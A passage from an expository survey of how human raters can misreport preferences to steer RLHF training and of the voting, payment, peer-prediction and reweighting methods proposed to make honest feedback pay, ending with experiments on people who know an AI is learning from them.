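Methods that use chance can also lose most of the available welfare. Suppose five raters have five different favourites but share a second choice, which each values at 0.99. The shared choice is worth 4.95 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. A method that picks a random rater's favourite therefore gets about a fifth of the available welfare, and with 100 raters it would get about a hundredth. This part of the proof is harder to extend to every method, because RLHF can capture how strong preferences are as well as their order, and nobody has yet fully described the strategy-proof rules for that case. The bound is therefore most secure for methods that don't use chance.

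It is also no worse than 1/k if the developer follows a randomly chosen rater and nobody values any answer below zero. Each rater then has a one-in-k chance of getting their favourite answer, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the total if every rater got their own favourite.

Raters presumably seldom disagree as sharply as those in the proof, so the bound is a poor guide to how far a strategy-proof method would fall short of optimal in practice. It does rule out a method that is both strategy-proof and close to optimal for all possible rater preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own median-based algorithm avoids the bound only by assuming that a model can produce every combination of features within fixed ranges, and even then it is only approximately strategy-proof.

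### Summing up a model in one vector

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by changing what counts as the outcome. In its framework, the trained model receives a stream of queries, each with a prompt and two candidate answers, and chooses between the answers with some probability. The paper measures each person's utility relative to a model that always chooses either answer with equal probability.

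A model's impact vector describes what the model does. For each query, the difference in features between the two answers is multiplied by how far the model's probability of picking the first answer is above one half. The impact vector is the average of these products over all the queries the model receives in use.

For example, suppose there are two equally common queries. In one, the first answer has 2 more units of detail and 1 less of caution than the second, and the model picks it 80% of the time. That contributes 0.3 × (2, −1) = (0.6, −0.3). In the other, the first answer has 2 more units of caution and the same amount of detail, and the model picks it 60% of the time, which contributes 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2). The average is (0.3, −0.05), so this model gives people more detail and slightly less caution than choosing answers by coin toss would. Someone who puts a weight of 1 on both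 features gains 0.25, and someone who puts a weight of 1 on caution alone loses 0.05.

In this framework, a model affects people's utility only through its impact vector, so a developer can compare training methods by comparing the vectors they produce. Given any two models, a single model can match any weighted average of their impact vectors, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

### Voting one query at a time

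Wojtowicz and colleagues used this framework to find a family of strategy-proof methods. The developer records which answer each rater prefers on each query and settles each query separately. The developer can use any rule that meets two conditions: more support for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it, and the model always gives an answer that all raters prefer. A majority vote on each query meets these conditions. So does having the model give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, for example 70% of the time if 70% of them do.

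Each rater's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each query, and an honest vote on a query raises its term as much as the rater can. Raters never have to trade influence on one query for influence on another. They also cannot exaggerate, because the developer counts only which side they vote for.

A model that picks answers in proportion to their support is a random dictatorship. On average, it has the same effect as drawing a rater at random for each query and answering as that rater would. The developer doesn't need to hold a lottery, because a single trained model can produce this effect through its own random choices.

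Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, where they prove that no method can produce a random dictatorship from comparisons alone. But their proof concerns a dictator who picks a favourite from all the possible answers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is tied. Every comparison is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the raters in the first case and of none in the second, so comparisons alone cannot determine how often A should win. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem because their dictator only ever chooses between two answers.

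A random dictatorship can waste a lot of welfare. Suppose that among ten users of the college-admissions chatbot, eight would each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about Pell Grants and two would each gain 10. Mentioning the grants would add 12 units overall, but a random dictatorship mentions them only 20% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how bad this can get. No floor of 1/k applies here because they measure utility relative to a coin toss, so it can be negative.

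To measure the loss in less extreme cases, they estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices and calculated how far a random dictatorship would fall short of the best possible welfare. The majority margin in the table is the gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides, averaged over queries. It is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they always split evenly.

| What people chose | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
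|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which of two chatbot answers was better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses accepted in exchange for honesty are substantial but far below the worst case, and they are smallest where people mostly agree. The trolley figure is the least certain, because the estimated preferences correctly predicted only 60% of people's other choices there, compared with 88% for the kidney choices. The calculation also assumes that people answer honestly, so it measures the loss from using a random dictatorship without estimating how much would be lost to lying under another method.

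### Ordinary RLHF as a randomly drawn rater

Developers may already be unknowingly using something close to a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if each query is as common in training as in use, a model trained by ordinary pooled RLHF has the same impact as answering each query the way a randomly drawn rater would. This follows from the same property of the fit that produces the Borda count. The fitted model gets most individual comparisons slightly wrong, but its errors cancel when summed over all queries, and the impact depends on the sum.

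A rater's choice on one pair shifts the scores of other answers, but under these assumptions those shifts do not change the choice's total impact. The rater can therefore treat each comparison as a separate vote between two options.

Pooled RLHF is strategy-proof if raters always pick the answer they prefer, but not if their choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, an honest rater who prefers one answer by a score difference of 1 picks it 73% of the time. By overstating that preference, the rater can push the figure towards 100%, which makes the model pick the answer slightly more often. However much the rater exaggerates, exaggerating more would help a little.

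If this rater supplies one in every 1,000 comparisons, they can gain at most 0.027 percentage points (27 divided by 1,000). A rater with a score difference of 5 already picks the preferred answer more than 99% of the time, so they can gain almost nothing.

Whether this counts as lying is also debatable. The rater's best strategy is to pick the answer they like better every time, which most people would call answering honestly. It is a misreport only because the definition treats wavering as part of the rater's true preferences. If the wavering comes from uncertainty or lapses of attention, the rater may not be able to stop it. The more important point for a developer is that, under these assumptions, no rater gains by picking an answer they like less.

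Noise-free answers also have a drawback, because the developer can no longer tell weak preferences from strong ones. Random variation in people's answers reveals how strongly they feel, which also gives them a way to exaggerate. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) builds on work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang to give a formula for the welfare that the best possible method can guarantee when it learns from honest comparisons. If raters pick the better answer 73% of the time even when the difference is as large as it can be, the guarantee is about 92% of the optimum. If their precision is ten times as high, so that they almost never make a mistake about such differences, the guarantee falls to about 20%.

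### When burying works and when it backfires

Burying B helped A's supporters when the developer always used the top-scoring answer, but it hurts them if the model draws two answers at random and chooses between them with the probabilities its fitted scores predict. Each answer's chance of appearing is then proportional to its Borda count. With honest raters, A appears 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. If two of A's supporters bury B, the figures become 40%, 33% and 27%. A's chance is unchanged, and the two raters have shifted probability from B to C, the answer they like least.

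Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, proved that choosing an option at random, with probability proportional to its Borda count, is strategy-proof. With three options, this amounts to drawing one voter at random and giving that voter's first choice a two-thirds chance and the second choice a one-third chance. Procaccia also proved that when there are many options, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee an expected Borda count much above half the highest count. Picking an option uniformly at random already achieves half.

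Real chatbots fall somewhere between these two cases. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to an earlier version. If the earlier version gave the three answers equally often, the trained model gives each one with a probability proportional to exp(score/s), where s is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this formula to the same five raters, with rounded figures.

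| How the model picks an answer | A, B and C if all raters are honest | A, B and C after two raters bury B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top-scoring answer | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Weak penalty, s = 0.1 | 5%, 95%, 0% | 93%, 6%, 0% |
| Strong penalty, s = 1 | 38%, 51%, 11% | 43%, 33%, 25% |
| Choice between two random answers | 40%, 47%, 13% | 40%, 33%, 27% |

With the weak penalty, burying works almost as well as it does when the top answer always wins. With the strong penalty, burying raises A's chance by 5 points but shifts nearly three times as much probability from B to C. A rater who thinks C is worthless would then bury B only if they valued it less than about a quarter as much as A. The harder a developer pushes a model towards high scores, the more a rater can gain by lying about which answers are better.

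Raters can also gain from burying when the choices in training differ from those in use. Suppose raters compare all three answers in training, but in use the model only chooses between A and B. Burying B then raises the chance that the model picks A from 42% to 57%, and the two raters who lie lose nothing because C never appears. A rater can safely praise a bad answer in training if they expect users never to see it.

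Even with just two answers, noise in raters' choices can give them an incentive to exaggerate. In the example of detail and caution, suppose the developer pools the two raters' comparisons and uses whichever answer wins more of them. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, X wins 53% of the comparisons when both raters are honest. If rater 1 exaggerates, X's share falls to 47% and Y wins. If both raters instead always pick the answer they prefer, rater 1 picks Y every time, whether honest or exaggerating, and the vote is tied either way.

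The results of Kleine Buening and colleagues and of Wojtowicz and colleagues are compatible because they assume different rules. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setup, raters can claim any intensity of preference up to a fixed limit and the answer with the highest total wins, so exaggeration has its greatest effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues get strategy-proofness by counting only which side each rater is on and by letting the model's choices vary with the level of support.

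### Which assumptions fit real training

The assumption that people answer without noise is the easiest of these to check, and it does not hold. In the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in two feedback datasets systematically leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts. Errors like these do not simply average out, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe them well either.

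Training probably does not closely match use. Developers collect comparisons on the prompts they have, often between answers from older models, and users then ask about other things. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not know which queries a model will face. A chatbot in use also writes an answer from scratch instead of choosing between two, which is why the strong-penalty row in the table differs from the row below it.

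The mathematics also relies on a fixed list of features with a weight for each, while real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their guarantees are exact only if the developer holds the model's internal representation fixed and trains a final linear layer on top of it. They tested whether more complicated preferences would change their welfare results by adding squared terms for each feature. These terms improved the overall fit only for the kidney choices, and ignoring them reduced welfare by at most 4% in any of the four datasets.

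Finally, each rater's share of the comparisons must not depend on what they report. This assumption is reasonable for hired raters who work through assigned batches, but doubtful for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because users decide how often to click. Someone who rates every answer on a favourite topic increases their own weight even if all their ratings are honest.

These departures from the theory probably matter little for an individual hired rater in a large pool, since one person's labels have so little effect. The main concern is that developers train models to score highly, which makes RLHF more like the cases in which burying benefits the person who does it.

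### What a bloc can do

Blocs can gain much more than individuals when the top-scoring answer always wins. Suppose six raters rank three answers B, A, C and four rank them A, B, C. Honest reports give B 16 points and A 14. If the four put B last, B drops to 12 and A wins against the wishes of the majority. A smaller bloc is enough when there are more answers. If all other raters rank B first and A second, the bloc can make A win whenever its share of the raters is larger than one divided by the number of answers. With 20 answers, 6 raters in 100 could do it, but each would have to rank all 18 remaining answers above B, which a developer might notice.

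Kim and colleagues prove that under the Borda count, a group's size does not limit how much it can gain from misreporting. They also point out that when two answers are almost tied, a tiny shift in support changes the model's behaviour completely. A group would do best to look for questions on which other people are evenly divided.

Burying is risky if the other side responds. In the example with five raters, suppose all three of A's supporters bury B. The other two prefer C to A, so they can respond by putting C first. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6, although C is nobody's true favourite and three of the five raters like it least.

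If the model instead follows a randomly drawn rater on each query, a bloc's influence is limited to its share of the comparisons, so a group that supplies 6% of them can decide at most 6% of the outcomes. But its members may still gain by trading votes. Suppose two raters disagree on two equally common queries, and each cares ten times as much about a different one. If both vote honestly, the model splits evenly on both queries. Both raters are better off if each votes the other's way on the query they care less about. Either could gain even more by breaking the deal, and the other would find this hard to detect if comparisons are anonymous.

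The limit on a bloc's influence also depends on the developer knowing how many people are taking part. One person with ten accounts gets ten chances of being the rater whose answer the model follows.

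## Methods designed to make honest feedback pay

Every method for making raters honest relies on an assumption about what they want. Some raters want to change the model, some want credit for being right, and many want to be paid for as little work as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated raters among the problems a developer may face. A remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a bonus for careful work gives a bored worker a reason to read the answers, but a rater intent on changing the model would give up the bonus to do so.

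### A median that ignores exaggeration

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care only about how the trained model behaves. They consider payments impractical in many real applications, so their algorithm changes only how the developer combines people's comparisons. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights on an answer's features that makes a rater's choices most probable. The algorithm has four steps:

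1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that the rater's choices leave plausible.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each rater and take the median on each feature. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Judge each possible model by the least favourable of those medians, and choose the model that does best.

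Using the median of raters' weights instead of the average removes the gain from exaggeration. Suppose three raters give caution weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, and the developer can set the model's caution anywhere from −1 to 1. The average weight is 0.2, so a developer using the average would make the model as cautious as possible. The third rater could prevent this by claiming a weight of −2, which would lower the average to −0.3 and make the model as incautious as possible. The median is 0.3 whether this rater reports −0.5 or −2, and pretending to like caution could only leave it there or raise it.

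The developer sets each feature to one end of its range, so only the sign of the median matters. Raters in effect hold a majority vote on each feature, much as they vote on each query in the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues.

This argument assumes that the developer knows everyone's weights exactly. With limited data, the plausible medians for caution might run from −0.1 to 0.7. Raising caution could then be a mistake, so the worst-case step leaves it at 0. This gives a rater who mildly likes caution a reason to exaggerate, because a stronger-looking preference might lift the whole range above zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their guarantee on social welfare still holds under this kind of exaggeration, since the exaggeration only makes the developer more certain whether the rater likes or dislikes caution.

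They also limit how much a rater can gain by misreporting. With high probability, the gain is at most

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, d is the number of features, k is the number of raters and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is large if a rater's questions leave some possible models poorly tested, for example because no question sets a cautious answer against a bold one. Raters can't influence κ, since the developer chooses the questions. C is a constant whose value the proof leaves open.

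Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the bound, while adding features to the reward model raises it. If a reward model had 1,000 features and each rater made 100 comparisons, d/n would be 10, and the bound would probably be too loose to be useful. The welfare guarantee needs even more data. One part of it gets worse as the number of raters grows, and a developer who doubled that number would need about four times as many comparisons from each rater to compensate.

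### Features that cannot be set separately

The guarantee also requires that the developer can set each feature independently within its range. Suppose instead the developer must choose between a detailed model, with one unit of detail and no caution, and a cautious model, with one unit of caution and no detail. Three raters have these weights.

| | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 |
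| Rater 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Median if all are honest | 2 | 3 |
| Median if rater 1 claims 4 for detail | 4 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, the cautious model wins and gives the raters a total utility of 10. If rater 1 exaggerates, the detailed model wins, which raises rater 1's utility from 1 to 2 but lowers the total to 8. The size of each median matters because the developer has to weigh one feature against the other. If a model could have a full unit of both, all three raters would get everything they wanted and none would have a reason to lie.

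Many features of chatbot answers conflict. An answer can't be both very short and very thorough, and a model that refuses more medical questions will answer fewer of them. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the questions where people have to compromise.

Because the algorithm ignores exaggeration, it also ignores how much people really care. In the earlier Pell Grants example, where two of the ten users had far more at stake than the rest, the average weight on mentioning the grants is 1.2 but the median is −1, so the algorithm would leave the grants out. In their proof that the algorithm approaches the best possible welfare, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median of many raters' weights as close to their average. That step fails for lopsided preferences like these, however many raters take part. They have not tried the algorithm on data, so it is unclear how often this would matter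 in practice.

### Charging groups for their influence

Payments let a developer take into account how strongly people feel. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing what its members like. The developer looks for the model that maximizes total value to all members minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

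If participation is free, a group can gain by lying, no matter what the other groups report, provided it sees some value in every answer and doesn't value them all equally. The method scales reports so that, for example, each member's favourite answer counts as 1. A group therefore can't exaggerate how much it likes its favourite, but it can understate how much it likes the other answers.

Suppose an emergency department has eight doctors and a research clinic has seven. They are choosing among three versions of a model, and the table gives each version's value in thousands of dollars.

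| Version | Emergency department | Clinic | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Balanced | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Thorough | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The balanced version wins if both groups are honest. If the emergency department reports a value of only 1 for the balanced version, that version's total falls to 6 and the brief one wins. Without payments, the lie raises the department's utility from 6 to 8.

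Sun and colleagues prevent this by adapting the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss they cause everyone else. Without the emergency department, the developer would have chosen the thorough version, which scores 7 − 1 = 6. The balanced version scores 5 when the department's own value is left out, so the department pays 6 − 5 = 1 and is left with a net value of 5. If it lies and gets the brief version, which scores 2 − 1 = 1 for the clinic, it pays 6 − 1 = 5 and is left with 3.

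Developers have little freedom to change these charges. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training objectives, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting a group's best strategy differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report. A developer could therefore give every group a fixed sum in advance, but couldn't reduce the extra amount a group pays for changing the outcome in its favor.

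To calculate the charges exactly, the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving out that group's preferences. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early. Early stopping preserves the incentive to be honest, but the developer may end up owing some groups money.

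The experiments tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with two simulated groups in each test. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate its disagreement with the other group. Either lie benefited the group only when the mechanism imposed no charges. No human raters took part, and the developer chose among blends of previously trained models, which takes much less computation than a full training run for every case.

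### What the charges do to rich and poor groups

Since each member's favourite counts as 1, a rich group can't simply outbid a poor one in this system. But the calculation assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. If it matters only a quarter as much to the emergency department, an honest report is worth 6 − 0.25 = 5.75 and the lie is worth 8 − 1.25 = 6.75, so the department will lie and pay. If a dollar matters seven times as much, the honest charge of 1 outweighs the benefit of 6, and the department would do better to pretend it has no preference, pay nothing and let the clinic have the thorough version.

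The setting Sun and colleagues chose partly answers this objection. Their groups are organisations that have similar values and already need to divide the cost of training, so charging them is not unusual. This defence would not work for a public consultation, where participants differ much more in wealth and have no training costs to share.

Another difficulty is that raters normally compare answers instead of putting prices on them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses these comparisons to estimate the values needed to calculate the charges. The gain from lying shrinks as each person answers more questions, but the guarantee holds only if each person answers more than d(d + 1)/2 questions, where d is the number of features. That is over 55 questions for ten features and over 5,050 for a hundred.

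### Paying raters when nobody knows the right answer

Hired raters often have no stake in the model, and their main temptation is to click without reading. To discourage this, data platforms commonly mix in questions with known answers and pay a bonus for getting them right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that such bonuses can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because raters can copy the AI's suggestion. Suppose a rater values the effort of answering carefully at 50 cents per question and gets 98% right by doing so. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the bonus must be at least $6.25 per correct answer to make the effort worthwhile (50 cents divided by 0.08, the gain in accuracy). The minimum rises to $50 if the AI is right 97% of the time.

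Questions about values usually have no known answer to check against. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules for such cases, bases a rater's pay on what other raters report. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) gives an example in which two people each observe something and report it. Each gets 1 if the reports match and loses 1 if they don't. If the other person is honest, someone who makes the effort to look and reports honestly earns 0.54 on average, after subtracting the cost of that effort. Someone who doesn't look earns 0 on average, and someone who looks and then lies loses 0.74.

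The condition that the other person is honest is a serious limitation. If both people always give the same answer without looking, they always match and earn 1 each, which is more than they would earn by being honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out the same weakness in the original peer prediction method (Miller et al., 2005). Honesty is an equilibrium in that method, but it isn't the best strategy regardless of what others do. Uninformative reports can also be an equilibrium and pay at least as well.

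Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, try to address laziness and lying together. In their model, a rater chooses both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a payment scheme meant to reward effort, make honesty an equilibrium and stop uninformed raters from settling on a profitable but uninformative answer. They only "hope to prove" that it meets these aims.

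### Raters who expect to be in the minority

Paying for agreement gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Someone who prefers B treats their own preference as weak evidence about other people's, and thinks a randomly chosen peer has a 70% chance of preferring A. If agreement earns a dollar, this person expects 70 cents for claiming to prefer A and 30 cents for truthfully reporting B. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) acknowledges that rewarding agreement can have this effect in general, but proposes a simple agreement payment for comparisons and rankings, including ratings of AI answers.

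The method of Miller and colleagues is fairer to minorities, because it treats each report as a forecast of a peer's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. In this example, the platform would translate "I prefer B" into a forecast that a peer has a 70% chance of preferring A, and "I prefer A" into a forecast of 82.5%, since people who prefer A also treat their own preference as evidence of what others prefer. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, a person who prefers B expects to receive 0.790 for reporting truthfully and 0.774 for lying.

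Honesty now earns more than lying, but only by 0.016, and only if the platform has the right figures. Someone who prefers B but thinks their own taste reveals nothing about others will put a peer's chance of preferring A at 80%, and so will expect to earn 0.830 for reporting B and 0.839 for reporting A. The method therefore works only if everyone starts from the same beliefs about what people like and each rater's preference is evidence about their peers' preferences. If a preference is purely personal, giving the same answer every time earns at least as much as honesty.

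*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in beliefs. But it applies the method to evaluating and training language models, and a developer can assemble such a pool from AI models more easily than from people. The proof also concerns the pool as a whole, so it may not reassure a rater who knows that their opinion is rare.

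Payment rules can also fail when people care about more than their average pay. If a platform gives a bonus only to raters whose score passes a threshold, for example, a lie that lowers a rater's average score might still raise the chance of passing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger guarantee, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given score. The researchers found that no existing peer prediction method naturally provides this without strong assumptions. Turning scores into lottery tickets solves the problem but often makes pay less responsive to the quality of the work. Their alternative works for questions with two possible answers and loses less of that responsiveness.

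Most peer prediction methods were not designed for comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) presents the first that was. The method assumes that people who tend to prefer A to B and B to C also tend to prefer A to C. Its tests used existing records of which sushi and which musicians people liked. These tests can show whether the method's assumptions fit real tastes, but not whether the payments would make anyone more honest, because the people in the records were not answering for these payments.

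### Giving accurate raters more influence

A developer can also reward raters with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that each rater wants as much weight as possible in future rounds of training. Raters report how likely they think it is that one answer is better than another. The developer trains on the weighted average of these reports, later learns which answer was in fact better, and updates every rater's weight:

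new weight = old weight × (1 − α × squared error),

where α controls how quickly the weights change and the squared error is an average over the round's questions.

A poorly designed reward for accuracy can encourage lies. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a rater gets a weight of 1 for being within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for being within 0.5 of it, and 0 otherwise. The truth is either 1 or 0. A rater who thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 1 expects a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 0.6, but a weight of 0.6 from exaggerating to 0.8. With squared error, the same rater expects an error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8, so honesty is better.

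The 2026 version is for tasks such as predicting traffic, where road sensors eventually show who was right. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Their earlier version uses customers' later experience to decide which answer was better. That may be reasonable for a summary but is much less so for a dispute over values. Suppose one of five raters reports a 10% preference for answers that customers consistently favour, while the other four report 90%. With the value of α that Hao and Duan recommend for five raters and 100 rounds, the dissenter would end up with less than one ten-thousandth of any other rater's weight.

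The method aims to find the most accurate rater and let the influence of the others fade, which is appropriate when one rater keeps misreading the traffic. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one ended with more than 90% of the total weight. But a developer who wants to represent a range of values needs influence to stay spread across raters.

A common alternative estimates each rater's reliability from how well they agree with the other raters, with no outside check. Hao and Duan prove that this doesn't make honesty the best strategy, because raters can look more reliable by siding with the majority. So it too punishes honest raters in the minority, without the benefit of rewarding people who are right.

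Whether the median encourages honest reports also depends on what raters want. If they care about the model, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, the median removes the reason to exaggerate. In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan assume instead that each rater wants the developer to use their report, so under the median all raters converge on the same number, which may be unrelated to their real views. Kleine Buening and colleagues think raters are more likely to care about the final model. That seems right for campaigners, but a worker whose future assignments depend on a reliability score may well care more about the score.

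The tests of reweighting did not involve human raters either. The 2024 paper used randomly generated preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. The 2026 paper trained GPT-2, an early language model, to detect whether radio channels were in use, with reports from radio receivers in place of human opinions.

Ordinary users' ratings are even harder to check, because users choose their own questions and needn't answer any twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better. If attentive users prefer the better model's answers 70% of the time, someone who picks them only half the time is probably clicking at random, and the developer can discard their ratings. This filters out careless ratings but gives no one a reason to be honest. It could also discard ratings from people who really prefer the weaker model's style, and it would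 miss a campaigner who lied about only one topic and answered everything else carefully.

### When raters coordinate

Most of these guarantees apply when one person misreports and everyone else's reports stay fixed. Under the feature-by-feature median, a bloc gains nothing by exaggerating on a single feature, because its members' honest reports already count fully on their side. But it can gain by trading votes across features. Suppose three raters each value a different feature at 5 and the other two at −1, and the developer can set each feature to any level from −1 to 1. If all are honest, a majority opposes every feature, so all three are set to −1 and each rater gets −3. If two raters agree to support each other's favourite, those two features are set to 1, and the two allies get 5 each while the third rater gets −7.

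Charges don't stop blocs from exaggerating their size either. Suppose two groups of three people want brief answers and a group of ten wants thorough ones. If each small group claims to have eleven members, brief answers win by 22 to 10. Neither small group pays a charge, because brief answers would still have won by 11 to 10 without its votes. A developer could prevent this by checking membership lists, which is easier with hospital departments than with anonymous users.

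In peer prediction, a bloc can agree on an answer and collect payments for matching. Under some designs, including the one in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, no other equilibrium pays more than honesty if everyone shares the same beliefs. That removes the financial reason to coordinate on uninformative answers, but a bloc that wants to change the model may not care about the money.

Accuracy-based weights are hardest for a bloc to manipulate when the truth comes from a source like a road sensor. Hao and Duan's 2026 method also tolerates occasional mistakes in the sensor data. If the data are wrong with probability at most 5%, a rater's best lie differs from their true belief by at most 0.05. But this holds only if the mistakes are independent of what raters report. If customers' ratings decide which answer was better, a bloc with members among those customers can make its own raters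 look accurate and gain more weight with every round.

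## Experiments with people who know that an AI is learning from them

Researchers have tested most methods for making raters honest only in simulations, so evidence of how people treat a learning system has to come from other studies. The most direct experiments use a music player and simple money games. People in these experiments change their behaviour when told that an AI will learn from it, but it is less clear that they do so to gain an advantage.

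Experimenters can't assign people a taste in music or a sense of fairness the way they assigned preferences in the school-choice experiments. Instead, they tell groups different things about the same system and compare how the groups behave.

### Listeners who trained a music player

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in very unusual ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random throughout, so differences between groups had to come from what the researchers told each group.

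The researchers told half the participants at the start that the player would recommend new artists to them at the end. They told the others only that the study was about the music people like in general. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group got no such information.

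Participants who heard about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, though the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. Participants who got no information used the buttons on about three fewer songs than the first group and about three more than the second.

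People who were promised recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, so they seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the player more about their taste.

Participants may do what they think the researchers want, an effect called experimenter demand. For example, someone who hears that likes matter may take it as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation. The message about listening time did not mention likes, yet people who saw it used fewer of them. Each participant also saw only one description of the study's purpose, so those who expected recommendations could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing. They still made about seven more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind, which no message had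 mentioned. The promise of recommendations also affected age groups differently, leading participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older participants to make 1.3 more.

These arguments make simple obedience unlikely, but they don't rule out that people who expected recommendations put in more effort. If people were strategically steering the algorithm towards better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should also have responded most to information about how it worked, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants brought a general belief from other platforms that likes count most. Alternatively, people may tend to express their taste in whatever form they think the system understands, whether or not they will benefit. People who press "like" more often on songs they really like aren't misreporting their preferences.

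Some participants said they had misreported their preferences. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands, and explained that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". After the sessions, the researchers asked everyone whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on other platforms. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. Some avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the platform wouldn't recommend too many similar ones, while others browsed privately or kept several accounts.

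The 47% is a rough figure. The question gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall or imagine it. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the reported standard deviation was 19 percentage points.

These listeners were trying to improve their own recommendations, which is usually the platform's goal too. A false thumbs-up for a punk song might mislead a platform that also uses it to judge the song's popularity, but the listener who gave it doesn't care what strangers hear. A rater who wants a chatbot to repeat a political message to everyone has a different aim, which the experiment did not test for.

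### Turning down money to teach an AI

The ultimatum game comes closer to a shared model. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them better off.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) asked online participants to respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI that makes offers, and reminded them every round with a message and a picture of a webcam. The control group heard nothing about training.

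The first experiment recruited 217 people and the second 339. In the second, one group expected that they would meet the AI they had trained in a later session, while another learned that only other people would meet it. The table shows how much less often each training group accepted unfair offers ($1 to $3). The differences are in standard deviations, calculated approximately from the published test statistics and group sizes.

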